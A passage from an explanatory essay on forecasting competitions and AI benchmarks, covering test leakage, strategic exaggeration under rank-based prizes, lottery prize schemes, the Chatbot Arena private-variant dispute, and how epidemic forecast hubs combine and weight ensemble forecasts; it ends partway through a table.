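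Sculley and colleagues reply that with so many teams looking, someone soon finds and reports a leak. That may often be true, but they also say that teams will exploit anything that helps them on the leaderboard, so a team that finds a leak has a reason to keep quiet until the prizes are awarded. Protection against leaks depends on how well the organisers build the test, and holding a competition doesn't guarantee that they will do this well.

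Their rule is also hard to apply to the strongest AI models. Kaggle can keep questions secret by running entrants' models on its own isolated computers, but the leading developers offer their best models only through their own servers. A private mathematics test would count as leaked once one of these models had taken it. Organisers could write new problems for every round, which is expensive, or ask about future events, such as next month's hospital admissions, because sending those questions to a company's servers doesn't reveal the answers.

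Hub experience also challenges the paper's claim that organisers must choose between a test that resists leaks and one that others can reproduce. Once the outcomes are known, a hub can publish every forecast, every version of the data and the scoring code. Anyone can then repeat the evaluation and check who won, though it is too late to enter the same contest. Private benchmarks can't allow this without revealing the questions they need to keep secret.

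The case for competitions is therefore strongest for entries made before the outcomes exist, and it doesn't extend to results that researchers later compare with a competition's archive. Google's 2024–25 study used the hub's targets, scoring rule and rival forecasts, but it didn't have to meet the weekly deadlines that had kept the corrected figures from everyone else.

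## Prizes, rankings and selective publication

Teams in a live hub submit their forecasts before the outcome occurs, so they can't copy it. They can still misstate their beliefs if this brings a reward. A proper scoring rule gives them no reason to do so if they want the best expected score, but many competitions instead reward rank, with a prize, a title or first place on a leaderboard.

### When only first place pays

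Suppose two forecasters estimate the chance that a new AI model will pass a test, and the one with the smaller squared error wins a prize. One believes the chance is 80% and expects the rival to report 90%. An honest report would win only if the model failed, which this forecaster thinks has a 20% chance. A report of 95% would win if the model passed, which the forecaster thinks has an 80% chance. Exaggerating raises the forecaster's expected squared error from 0.16 to 0.1825 but makes winning the prize four times as likely. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) uses these two beliefs to show how ranking distorts the incentives of a proper score.

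Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, found that forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival should typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%. Even a weak wish to win can be enough. In one example, exaggerating to 95% adds 0.0225 to the expected error and 60 percentage points to the chance of winning. This is worthwhile for anyone who values a win at more than 0.0375 points, on a scale where the worst possible error is 1.

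The rival can exaggerate too. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) analyses a contest in which two entrants forecast a single event. One entrant knows that the event has a 90% chance, while the other can't tell whether the chance is 10% or 90% and so believes it is 50%. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy, neither reports its real belief. The informed entrant reports 100%, and the uninformed one picks 0% or 100% at random. The uninformed entrant then wins 30% of the time, compared with 10% for an honest report of 50% against the same opponent.

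When forecasters predict a number, a slightly dishonest report can improve their chance of winning a prize. Suppose three forecasters all think a model's test score is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and the closest estimate wins. If all three report 50, each has a one-third chance of winning. A forecaster who switches to 49 wins whenever the score is below 49.5, which is almost half the time. Switching to 0 would reduce the chance to one-quarter, because 0 is the closest estimate only when the score is below 25. The prize therefore rewards reports that differ from the others, but the most extreme report isn't always the best choice.

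Some entrants choose their forecasts to improve their chance of placing well. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 Kaggle contest to forecast the US college basketball tournament. In an interview that Witkowski and colleagues quote, he described modelling both the games and the entries that competitors were likely to submit, then searching for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five. Sempere and a co-author describe a similar temptation in a contest to forecast the margin of the presidential vote in Georgia, which gave a prize only for first place. A close race was the most likely result, but many others would predict that, so a bolder forecast could have a better chance of winning.

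Exaggeration also makes the results harder to interpret. Lichtendahl and Winkler point out that it can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident. If outcomes often fall outside entrants' ranges, organisers can't tell from the scores alone whether entrants overestimated how much they knew or were playing for rank. Organisers could correct for the exaggeration if they knew how much each entrant exaggerated, but they would need a good model of entrants' motives to estimate that.

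Exaggeration may do less harm to a combined forecast. Witkowski and colleagues report that earlier research found that, under one common model of forecasters' information, a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. But they argue that better methods of combining forecasts can make use of honest reports.

### Do long competitions make entrants honest?

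These incentives do not necessarily fade over a hundred questions. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) writes that honesty is best "in the long run", because honest reports give the lowest expected total of squared errors. Monroe and colleagues cite this remark as an example of a widespread belief that entrants will be roughly truthful if there are enough questions. But Aldous's claim was only about the expected score, and Aldous also notes in the paper that entrants who care only about winning should not report truthfully.

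Aldous's main result is that luck can decide a tournament even if nobody plays strategically. In one simulation, 300 entrants forecast 100 events. Their typical error in estimating the true probabilities was spread evenly across entrants, from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate entrant, and the most accurate entrants never won.

A less accurate forecaster can win a competition by luck. Suppose 100 events each have a 50% chance of happening. A perfect forecaster reports 50% every time and always has a total squared error of 25. An entrant who randomly reports 40% or 60% has an expected total of 26, but has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. With twenty such entrants, there is about a 95% chance that at least one does. The best forecasters make nearly identical predictions and get nearly identical scores, while the predictions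 and scores of less accurate forecasters vary more, and a few of them score better by chance.

This result depends on some entrants being almost perfect. When Aldous raised everyone's error, accurate entrants won more often than inaccurate ones, though less reliably than one might expect. The simulation also treats entrants' errors as independent, whereas real forecasters often read the same evidence and err in the same direction. Still, the simulation shows that winning one tournament is weak evidence of being the best forecaster, so someone choosing whom to consult should look at several seasons.

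Monroe and colleagues found that under the usual rule, in which the highest total score wins, a forecaster who is far ahead can gain by being less confident than the evidence warrants. In their example, one entrant knows that each event has a 90% chance of going a particular way, while the rivals know nothing and report about 50%. With at least 32 events, the informed entrant is more likely to win by reporting 70% than by reporting close to 90%. To beat a rival who always reports 50%, an honest entrant needs more than 70% of the events to go the expected way, while one who reports 70% needs only 60%.

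That proves that adding questions doesn't always restore honest reporting, but the gain from misreporting in this example is tiny. With 32 events, the honest entrant would win more than 99.9% of the time. Hedging matters more when the lead is modest. Suppose there are 100 events with a 60% chance each, and the only rival always reports 50%. If ties count as half a win, an entrant who reports 60% wins about 84% of the time, and one who reports 55% wins about 94%. Hedging reduces the leader's expected margin of victory but makes an upset less likely.

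Their positive result covers two well-matched entrants. If each has a realistic chance of winning and is unsure enough about how the events will turn out and what the other will report, both will report nearly what they believe. In a close and noisy contest, each extra point on a question adds about the same amount to the chance of winning, so the best way to win is to maximise the expected score. The possible distortion on any one question shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of questions, so halving it takes about sixteen times as many questions.

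The conditions for this result also tend to fail in long competitions, because a small difference in skill eventually produces a clear leader. Monroe and colleagues haven't proved a similar result for more than two entrants. They expect exaggeration to return when there are many entrants, because each strong forecaster has to beat the luckiest of many strong rivals.

They suggest that organisers show less on the leaderboard during a competition, because entrants who know they are far ahead or far behind have more reason to distort their forecasts. They also conjecture that, with enough events, the highest-total rule usually picks one of the best forecasters even if entrants misreport. If so, the rule may be good enough for awarding a title. It is riskier for a forecast hub, because users act on the forecasts themselves.

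### Awarding the prize by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no competition with a single prize can always give entrants a strict reason to be honest unless chance plays a part in choosing the winner. Their solution is a lottery in which better forecasts earn better odds. For one event and n entrants, it works as follows:

chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

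The score is 1 minus the squared error, or another proper score that stays between 0 and 1. Every entrant starts with an equal chance. The organisers raise it for entrants who beat the average of the others and lower it for those who fall short. The adjustments cancel out, so the chances always add up to 100%. Here are the odds for three entrants:

| Report | Score if the event happens | Chance of the prize | Score if it doesn't | Chance of the prize |
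|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | 38.7% | 0.19 | 18.7% |
| 70% | 0.91 | 34.7% | 0.51 | 34.7% |
| 50% | 0.75 | 26.7% | 0.75 | 46.7% |

Entrants can't change their rivals' scores, so they can improve their odds only by raising their own expected score, and under a proper score the best way to do that is to report honestly. In the earlier contest between forecasters with beliefs of 80% and 90%, the one who believes 80% would expect a 50.5% chance of the prize from reporting honestly and 49.4% from exaggerating to 95%. Dividing each score by the total of all scores wouldn't have the same effect. The total depends on what happens, so entrants would gain by shifting their reports towards the less likely outcome.

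The drawback is a noisy result, because no forecaster's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, where n is the number of entrants. With 100 entrants, even the best forecaster has at most a 2% chance. Averaging the odds over many events doesn't raise that limit.

A second version holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100% as the number of events grows, but getting close can take a very large number of events. In Aldous's simulation of two entrants with typical errors of 10 and 25 percentage points, the better one had the higher total on 100 questions 97% of the time. With event lotteries, the better one would win only about 52% of the lotteries and would take the prize about two-thirds of the time. Raising that to 97% would require nearly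 2,000 questions.

The second version also gives entrants a strict incentive to be honest only if they think that news about one event is irrelevant to the others. Questions about AI capabilities would often break this condition, because one strong new model could settle a dozen of them. The original lottery doesn't need the events to be independent, but it keeps the 2/n limit. Neither version works with the log score, which has no lower bound. Benchmark percentages are easier to accommodate because they lie between 0 and 100, so organisers can rescale the errors.

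Organisers have rarely adopted these schemes, according to Monroe and colleagues. A developer at Cultivate Labs, which builds forecasting platforms, commented on Sempere's post that the company had tried lottery prizes and found them "somewhat helpful". Sempere writes that entrants have little reason to work hard if the odds are nearly equal, but again have an incentive to exaggerate if the odds strongly favour the top few places. Paying every entrant according to score avoids the lottery, but requires many small payments and attracts less publicity than one large prize.

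### What hub teams competed for

CDC paid $75,000 to the single winner of its first influenza contest. The later hubs relied mainly on rewards a team could earn without finishing first. Eligible forecasts went into the official ensemble, contributors could co-author papers about the results, and a good record helped a team's reputation. Some teams also received funding for their forecasting.

The rewards that forecasting hubs offer, such as a place in the ensemble and reputation, give teams less reason to exaggerate than a single prize does. A team gets its forecast into the ensemble by meeting the entry requirements, and it gains nothing there by differing from its rivals' forecasts. But the hubs' evaluations and public leaderboards also rank the models, which affects reputation, so a team that badly wants to come first has some of the same incentives as a contestant for a cash prize.

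There is little direct evidence of how the rewards affected teams' behaviour, because the hubs didn't offer cash prizes to some teams and co-authorship to others. The rewards were at least compatible with wide participation. Nine entrants completed the 2013–14 prize contest, while 34 teams took part in the 2025–26 influenza season. But the pandemic drew many researchers into forecasting between those seasons, and shared software made entering easier, so the increase can't be due only to the change in rewards.

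Teams that had taken part in FluSight for more years made more accurate forecasts. Practice is a plausible reason, since a returning team has seen where its model failed and how the surveillance data behave. But weaker teams may also have been more likely to leave. If ten teams enter and the five worst drop out after a season, the other five will look better on average than a new intake, even if none has improved. Comparing each team's accuracy relative to the baseline across seasons would help separate the two explanations.

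If practice does much to improve teams' forecasts, organisers should make it easy for teams to return. A stable format and a reward for taking part over several seasons would help more than a large prize for a single round. AI forecasting competitions face an extra difficulty because a bot's maker may replace the underlying model between rounds, and the bot's scores would then improve even if the maker had learned nothing.

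### Publishing the best of several attempts

An entrant can climb a ranking without improving by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. The hubs limited this by requiring each team to designate a primary model for the evaluations and by keeping every submitted forecast, including the failures, in the public archive. Teams could still try many versions on past data before submitting one, but this couldn't inflate their official scores, which were based on outcomes that hadn't happened yet when they submitted.

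The inflation is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a developer tests several equally good variants, and each measured score is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error. The highest score will probably exceed the true value by chance. The table shows the expected excess, first in standard errors and then in points for a test with a standard error of five points.

| Variants tested | Expected inflation in standard errors | Expected inflation in points |
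|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11.2 |

The first few extra variants add the most inflation. Going from one variant to ten adds about 1.5 standard errors, while going from ten to 27 adds about 0.5. Collecting four times as much data for each variant would halve the inflation at every step.

When variants also differ in quality, as they usually do, some of the winner's lead is real. Suppose a developer tests 27 variants, again with a standard error of five points. How much of the lead comes from quality rather than luck depends on how much the variants' true scores differ, measured here by their standard deviation.

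| Real spread among variants | Winner's measured lead over the average variant | Part due to quality | Part due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 points | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| 20 points | 41 | 39 | 2 |

A large gain in score from testing many variants can therefore be mostly real, to the extent that the test measures quality. The calculation for equally good variants gives the gain to expect from luck when no variant is better than the others.

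### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

These two effects were central to a dispute about Chatbot Arena, the preference leaderboard later renamed LMArena and then Arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled its contests between January and March 2025. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and another 16 on the site's leaderboard for models that handle images. They also found ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. The site didn't require developers to publish the results of private tests, so a developer could release its best variant and leave the other scores unpublished.

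Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard. LMArena also had an interest, since it depended on developers to supply models.

Singh and colleagues tested the effect by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. A simulation suggested that private testing could raise the best score much further, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for the gain, about 100 points with ten variants and about 50 with 20.

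LMArena argued in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation had little to do with its site, because the researchers had chosen how widely the scores varied. It estimated the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. An unsigned technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, added that the simulation mixed up lucky scores with real differences between variants, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

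LMArena's estimate that luck adds 11 points is right. It matches the table above for 50 equally good variants and a standard error of about five points. On the site's rating scale, a lead of 11 points means that voters would prefer the higher-rated model about 51.6% of the time. The 17-point gap between identical copies is consistent with this estimate because each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points.

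But a few points can change a model's rank considerably on a crowded leaderboard. The two identical copies were five places apart, and a developer could have advertised the higher rank. Readers who treat ranks as exact contribute as much to the practical problem as the private tests do.

Singh and colleagues also called private testing an undisclosed policy, while LMArena replied that its rules had been public since March 2024. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted a rule in April of that year that allowed developers to test unreleased models anonymously, so the practice itself wasn't secret. However, LMArena also promised in its reply that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every developer could test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing rules hadn't made this clear. A small laboratory could easily have read those rules without realising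 that a rival might test 27 variants.

LMArena denied favouring large companies and noted that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. This is evidence that LMArena didn't restrict private testing to favoured developers. But even when all developers have the same permission, a company with dozens of variants can use unlimited private testing more, and gain more from it, than a laboratory with one.

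### Private tests as a source of data

Developers also learn from private tests what the site's visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received about 30%. When the researchers went from one variant of their own to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

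"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions marked by a language model, so the result doesn't show how much a model's rating from human voters would rise. The objection is sound, but the experiment still suggests that a developer with more of the site's data can fit its models to the preferences of the site's visitors without making them better in general.

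One apparent disagreement about data results from different definitions of an open model. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and gave its own figure of 40.9% for open models. Singh and colleagues published estimates of 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models that release only their weights. These add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

### A ranked model that differed from the released one

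When Meta launched Llama 4, the version it had entered on LMArena's leaderboard was customised to appeal to human voters and differed from the version the public could download. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). It added the public version to the site and promised to update its policies.

LMArena's main defence is that any luck disappears as new votes come in. This holds only if the new votes are for the same model. If the public gets a different version, votes for the original don't show how good the released one is.

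### What Arena has changed

In its reply, LMArena promised to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release, but only if its developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The rule it introduced on 18 September 2025, recorded in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, applies to any model that was tested anonymously before release. The model's score is now "preliminary" until it has received enough new votes, though the organisers no longer specify how many.

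If votes from private testing still count, they can keep a model's score inflated even after new votes are added. Suppose a model's score is ten points too high after 3,000 votes in private testing. If the organisers add 2,000 new votes and keep the old ones, about six points of the inflation remain, and reducing it to one point would take 27,000 new votes. Using only the new votes removes the expected inflation, although the smaller sample makes the score less precise. Arena can restrict votes by date, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated one Claude model's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

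The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also address the substitution problem. A developer that wants a score listed before the full release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model that was tested. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Arena also publishes a list of the models it has retired, which meets another of Singh and colleagues' requests.

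Singh and colleagues' central demand was that Arena publish every result, including those of private variants, and Arena hasn't accepted it. Developers may still test multiple variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before testing is complete. They had also proposed a strict limit on testing, such as three variants at a time, but the only limit mentioned in Arena's current rules is the site's capacity. If a model is already public, however, Arena doesn't stop testing it once it has started, and it publishes the score.

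LMArena has defended ranking only public models on the grounds that people can try them and check the results. That is a good reason to keep unreleased variants out of the ranking, but the site could still state how many variants a developer tested before choosing one. Readers could then estimate the role of luck without learning anything about unreleased products. Testing unreleased models is common enough for this disclosure to matter. By its second anniversary, LMArena had evaluated more than 400 public models and run more than 300 tests of unreleased ones.

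### Why fixed tests have a harder problem

A lucky score can stand indefinitely on a benchmark with a fixed set of questions, because no new data arrive to correct it, as daily votes can on Arena. Suppose a developer runs 27 variants on a 500-question test, and each has a true score of 70%. The standard error of each score is about two percentage points. If the errors were independent, the highest score would average about 74%.

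The real inflation would usually be smaller, because all the variants answer the same questions and so their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.75, the expected inflation would fall by half, to about two points, which could still change the order at the top of a close ranking.

Organisers can remove this inflation by giving the chosen variant a new set of questions and publishing only the second score. The developer can use the first set to find its best variant, as long as it commits to that variant before seeing the second. Hub teams followed the same order each week. They chose a model using past data, and the hub scored it on later outcomes.

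## Combining many forecasts into one

A ranking shows which teams have forecast well, but a health department needs one forecast to act on, so hubs combine their entries into an ensemble each week. The organisers have to choose a formula and decide whether teams with better records should count for more. They can also judge each entrant by how much worse the ensemble would have been without it.

### Means, medians and outliers

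Hubs usually take the mean or median of the teams' forecasts at each probability level, so one team's mistake can shift the ensemble's whole range as well as its central estimate. In the example below, three teams forecast next week's deaths in one state, and then team C mistakenly adds a zero to the end of every number.

| | 2.5% quantile | 50% quantile | 97.5% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 80 | 100 | 130 |
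| Team B | 90 | 120 | 170 |
| Team C | 100 | 140 | 210 |
| Mean of the three | 90 | 120 | 170 |
| Median of the three | 90 | 120 | 170 |
| Team C with the mistake | 1,000 | 1,400 | 2,100 |
| New mean | 390 | 540 | 800 |
| New median | 90 | 120 | 170 |

If 150 people then died, the outcome would fall inside the median ensemble's 95% interval and far below the mean ensemble's.

The real hubs also received wild forecasts. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) shows two teams' February 2021 forecasts of deaths in Ohio, which differed by several orders of magnitude. The latest data at the time contained a large spike in deaths, which the next week's revision spread over earlier weeks. The US hub had already switched from the mean to the median in July 2020. The European hub did the same a year later, after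 anomalous forecasts had made the ranges in its combined forecast extremely wide.

*Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) compares using the mean and the median to combine forecasts over a year. For deaths one week ahead, the mean had 81% more error than the baseline, while the median had 39% less. The mean did slightly better for cases one week ahead, so the median's advantage depends on how often extreme forecasts occur.

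The median's weakness is that a lone correct warning moves it as little as a typing error does. Ray and colleagues considered removing extreme forecasts before combining the rest, but noted that sometimes only one or two models had captured exponential growth. A filter strict enough to catch every mistake might have removed those models' forecasts too.

Combining quantiles can also hide disagreement. Suppose one forecaster expects 90 to 110 deaths and another expects 190 to 210. Averaging their quantiles gives 140 to 160, a range that both consider very unlikely. A mixture averages the forecasters' probabilities instead, so it puts half the probability around 100 and half around 200. Ray and colleagues note that a mixture becomes wider when teams disagree, though extreme forecasts would affect it. Metaculus uses mixtures to combine numerical forecasts. They would suit a question on which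 some forecasters expect a new AI model to raise scores sharply and others expect no change, because averaging the quantiles would predict a smaller rise that neither group expects.

### How accurate the ensembles were

In the US deaths evaluation, the hub's ensemble had a relative WIS of 0.61, slightly better than the two best individual models (0.63 and 0.64). According to *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, only the ensemble beat the baseline in every location. Its relative WIS ranged from 0.4 in New York, New Jersey and Indiana to 0.9 in Vermont and two of the territories.

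The ensemble ranked in the top half for more than three-quarters of its forecasts, but it made the single best forecast less often than any other model. Both results come from taking a middle value of the teams' forecasts. The ensemble is rarely much worse than most models, but when the outcome is above or below the ensemble's forecast, some team's forecast on that side is usually closer.

The ensemble did worse when the epidemic changed direction. Combining forecasts can't predict a turn that most of the teams missed. The ensemble tended to forecast too few deaths as they rose and too many as they fell. In its worst week for four-week-ahead forecasts, in early December 2020, 15 of 26 other models did better.

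Nobody knew in 2020 which model would turn out best, so a lead of 0.02 over that model probably understates the benefit of combining dozens of teams' forecasts. A more realistic comparison is with picking the model that has the best record so far. Taylor and Taylor (2022), in *Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality*, tried this for each state and week over 74 weeks of US death forecasts. The chosen models had an average WIS of 62.0, about 20% worse than the 51.6 for the median of all the forecasts.

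The European results were similar. Sherratt and colleagues report a median relative WIS of 0.71 for the ensemble and 1.04 for the individual models, so the typical entry was slightly worse than the baseline. The ensemble beat 83% of the individual models' scores for cases and 91% of those for deaths. Its advantage for cases shrank quickly at longer horizons, with relative WIS rising from 0.62 at one week to 0.90 at four weeks. For deaths, relative WIS rose only from 0.69 to 0.76. In the registered study of Germany and Poland, Bracher and colleagues found that ensembles did well but weren't clearly better than individual models.

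Later European forecasts of flu-like illness and acute respiratory infections followed the same pattern. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025) reports that the ensemble beat the baseline and the individual models in most countries over two winters. The ensemble did relatively worse in some weeks, probably partly because fewer teams participated.

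The US influenza ensemble faced stronger competition. It came second in 2021–22, with a relative WIS of 0.82, and fifth in 2022–23, with 0.77, according to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*. A Carnegie Mellon model won the first season with 0.74 and beat the ensemble again in the second with 0.67, so relying on the first season's winner would have worked better than using the ensemble in the second. But the second season's winner, MOBS-GLEAM, would have been hard to predict from its first-season score, since it improved from 1.02, slightly worse than the baseline, to 0.61.

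The ensemble's clearest strength in those two seasons was consistency across places. In 2022–23, its relative WIS ranged from 0.63 to 1.00 across all locations, while individual models' scores for single states ranged from 0.32 to 12.35. A state health department uses the forecast for its own state, so avoiding a very inaccurate local forecast may matter more to it than a model's national ranking.

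### Should better teams count for more?

Equal weights seem wasteful when some teams have much better records. A trained ensemble uses past scores to set the weights, while an untrained one counts every team equally. Ray and colleagues used this formula:

weight of a model = e^(−θ × its recent relative WIS) ÷ the sum of the same term for all models

The number θ controls how strongly the weights favour the better models. If θ is 0, all the weights are equal. Each week, Ray and colleagues chose the θ that would have worked best over the previous 12 weeks. Taylor and Taylor used a simpler rule that makes each weight proportional to 1 divided by the model's past interval score. The table applies both rules to the same past scores for three models.

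| Past score | θ = 0 | θ = 2 | θ = 10 | Inverse score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 33% | 54% | 95% | 45% |
| 1.0 | 33% | 30% | 5% | 31% |
| 1.3 | 33% | 16% | 0.2% | 24% |

Organisers can weight a median as well as a mean. They sort the forecasts from lowest to highest and add up the weights until they reach half the total. The forecast at that point is the weighted median. It doesn't protect against a model's errors if that model holds more than half the weight. If team C in the earlier example had 60% of the weight, its mistaken 1,400 would become the ensemble's central forecast.

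Until April 2021, while Ray and colleagues were developing their methods, trained ensembles beat untrained ones for both cases and deaths. They then fixed their choices and tested them on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. Training still improved the death forecasts but made the case forecasts worse.

The reason was that models' relative skill at forecasting cases changed quickly. In July 2021, the model Karlen-pypm was the only one in the US hub to forecast rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. The trained ensemble gave it more weight as its good scores accumulated. Karlen-pypm then kept forecasting growth as the wave began to recede, and within weeks it had the worst score. Much the same happened with JHUAPL-Bucky in the Omicron wave the following January. For deaths, Karlen-pypm and UMass-MechBayes performed well for long periods,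 so their past scores were a useful guide to their later performance.

Ray and colleagues responded by testing limits on the weight of any one model. On past forecasts of cases, a limit of 20% or 30% greatly reduced the error, mostly near the peaks of waves. The US hub adopted a trained ensemble for deaths in November 2021 and added a 30% limit in January 2022.

Taylor and Taylor's results are more favourable to weights. For weekly deaths, inverse-score weights improved the 95% intervals by about 12% over the simple mean, compared with about 8% for the unweighted median. Across all intervals, however, the median improved on the mean by about 7%, and inverse-score weights by about 4%. For cumulative deaths, where extreme forecasts did more damage, the median was 43% better than the mean and the most accurate method overall. They also calculated past scores from death counts as they stood in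 January 2022, so the weights may have benefited from leakage.

In Europe, the trained ensembles that Ray and colleagues had chosen did worse than the unweighted median for both cases and deaths. About half the European models covered only a few countries, so an ensemble of the ten best models often had few forecasts to combine in a given country. Becker and colleagues avoided this by choosing the best recent models separately in each of five countries with many entries. They still found no consistent gain, whether or not they weighted the chosen models.

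### Three influenza seasons

The most recent US comparison gives some support to both trained and untrained ensembles. In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested six trained ensembles, all weighted means or medians, on forecasts of influenza hospital admissions. The weights were trained on the previous two, four or six weeks, with a 30% limit on any model's weight. The table gives each ensemble's error divided by the unweighted median's error, so a figure below 1 means that training helped.

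| Method | US 2022–23 | US 2023–24 | US 2024–25 | States 2022–23 | States 2023–24 | States 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| Mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Mean, 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
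| Mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.04 |

In every column, at least one trained ensemble beat the unweighted median, and training helped in 23 of the 36 comparisons. But the best of six methods will often look good by chance, as will the best of a developer's several variants. An organiser has to choose a method before the season, and choosing the previous season's best for the national forecast would have given 1.11 in 2023–24 and 1.08 in 2024–25, worse than the unweighted median both times. For the states, it would have given 0.97 and then 1.04.

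Training also requires waiting for forecasts to accumulate. Teams change their models between seasons, so Frutos and colleagues retrained the methods from scratch each year and began their comparison only after six weeks of forecasts. Influenza came early in 2022–23, so they couldn't compare all the methods before the peak. They conclude that the unweighted median may be preferable until one trained method consistently does better.

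Economists have known this problem for decades as the forecast combination puzzle. The best weights would beat equal weights if anyone knew them, but organisers have to estimate them from a short and noisy record. If the ranking of models is also changing, the estimated weights reflect an outdated ranking. A new competition should therefore start with an unweighted median and run a trained version beside it. The organisers can switch once the trained version has scored better on forecasts submitted in advance, as the US hub did for deaths.

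### Why adding more forecasts stops helping

Averaging works because one forecast's error can cancel another's. Suppose N forecasts each have an error with variance σ², and the correlation between any two errors is ρ. The variance of their average contains N terms of σ² and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ², all divided by N², which simplifies to:

variance of the average error = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

Adding forecasts shrinks the second part but does not change ρ. The typical size of an error is the square root of its variance. The table shows the typical error of the average as a percentage of a single forecast's typical error.

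| Forecasts averaged | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 50% | 84% | 96% |
| 10 | 32% | 80% | 95% |
| 28 | 19% | 78% | 95% |

The middle column is probably closest to the hubs. Dudley and Eisenberg (2026), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, compared the errors of models that forecast cases for the US hub and found an average correlation of about 0.60. When they sorted the models into four families, the average correlation within families was 0.91. They attribute this to modellers using similar methods and the same few sources of data.

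At a correlation of 0.6, the first four forecasts provide most of the available gain. Becker and colleagues found a similar pattern when they built ensembles from every possible combination of European models. The improvement usually slowed after three or four models, although larger ensembles varied less in quality. They advise gathering about four to six models and taking the unweighted median.

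Dudley and Eisenberg's illustration exaggerates how much accuracy is lost when models' errors are correlated, because it divides the typical error by the number of models, whereas averaging independent errors divides the variance by that number. By the correct formula, the average of 28 unbiased models with independent errors, each with 95% of the baseline's error, would have about 18% of the baseline's error. The real ensemble of death forecasts had 66% of the baseline's average absolute error, which is still much higher.

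The formula also assumes that errors average out to zero. If every team's forecast of deaths is 20% too low because none has allowed for a new variant, the ensemble forecast will also be 20% too low, however many teams join.

Dudley and Eisenberg recommend that hubs recruit different kinds of model, but Becker and colleagues found no clear advantage for ensembles that mixed mechanistic models, which simulate how a disease spreads, with statistical ones. Measuring the distance between models' predictions didn't help them identify good ensembles either. One possible reason is that models of different types can still make the same mistakes if they use the same case counts. The European pool contained no near-identical models, so they couldn't tell how much harm copies would do.

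### Measuring what each model adds

If errors can cancel, a model's own accuracy is an incomplete guide to its value. Kim, Ray and Reich (2024), in *Beyond forecast leaderboards*, measure a model's contribution by removing it:

contribution = ensemble's error without the model − ensemble's error with it

Suppose three models forecast 130, 135 and 190 deaths, and 150 people die. The mean forecast is 151.7, an error of only 1.7. Without the forecast of 190, the mean would be 132.5 and the error 17.5. Including the least accurate model therefore reduces the error by 15.8 deaths, because its overestimate offsets the other two models' underestimates.

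Kim and colleagues also use a second measure, adapted from the Shapley value, which economists use to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. The measure averages the effect of adding the model to every possible group of the other models. The two measures disagree here.

| Forecast | Own error | Contribution to the full ensemble | Average contribution over all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
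| 130 | 20 | 10.8 | 12.3 |
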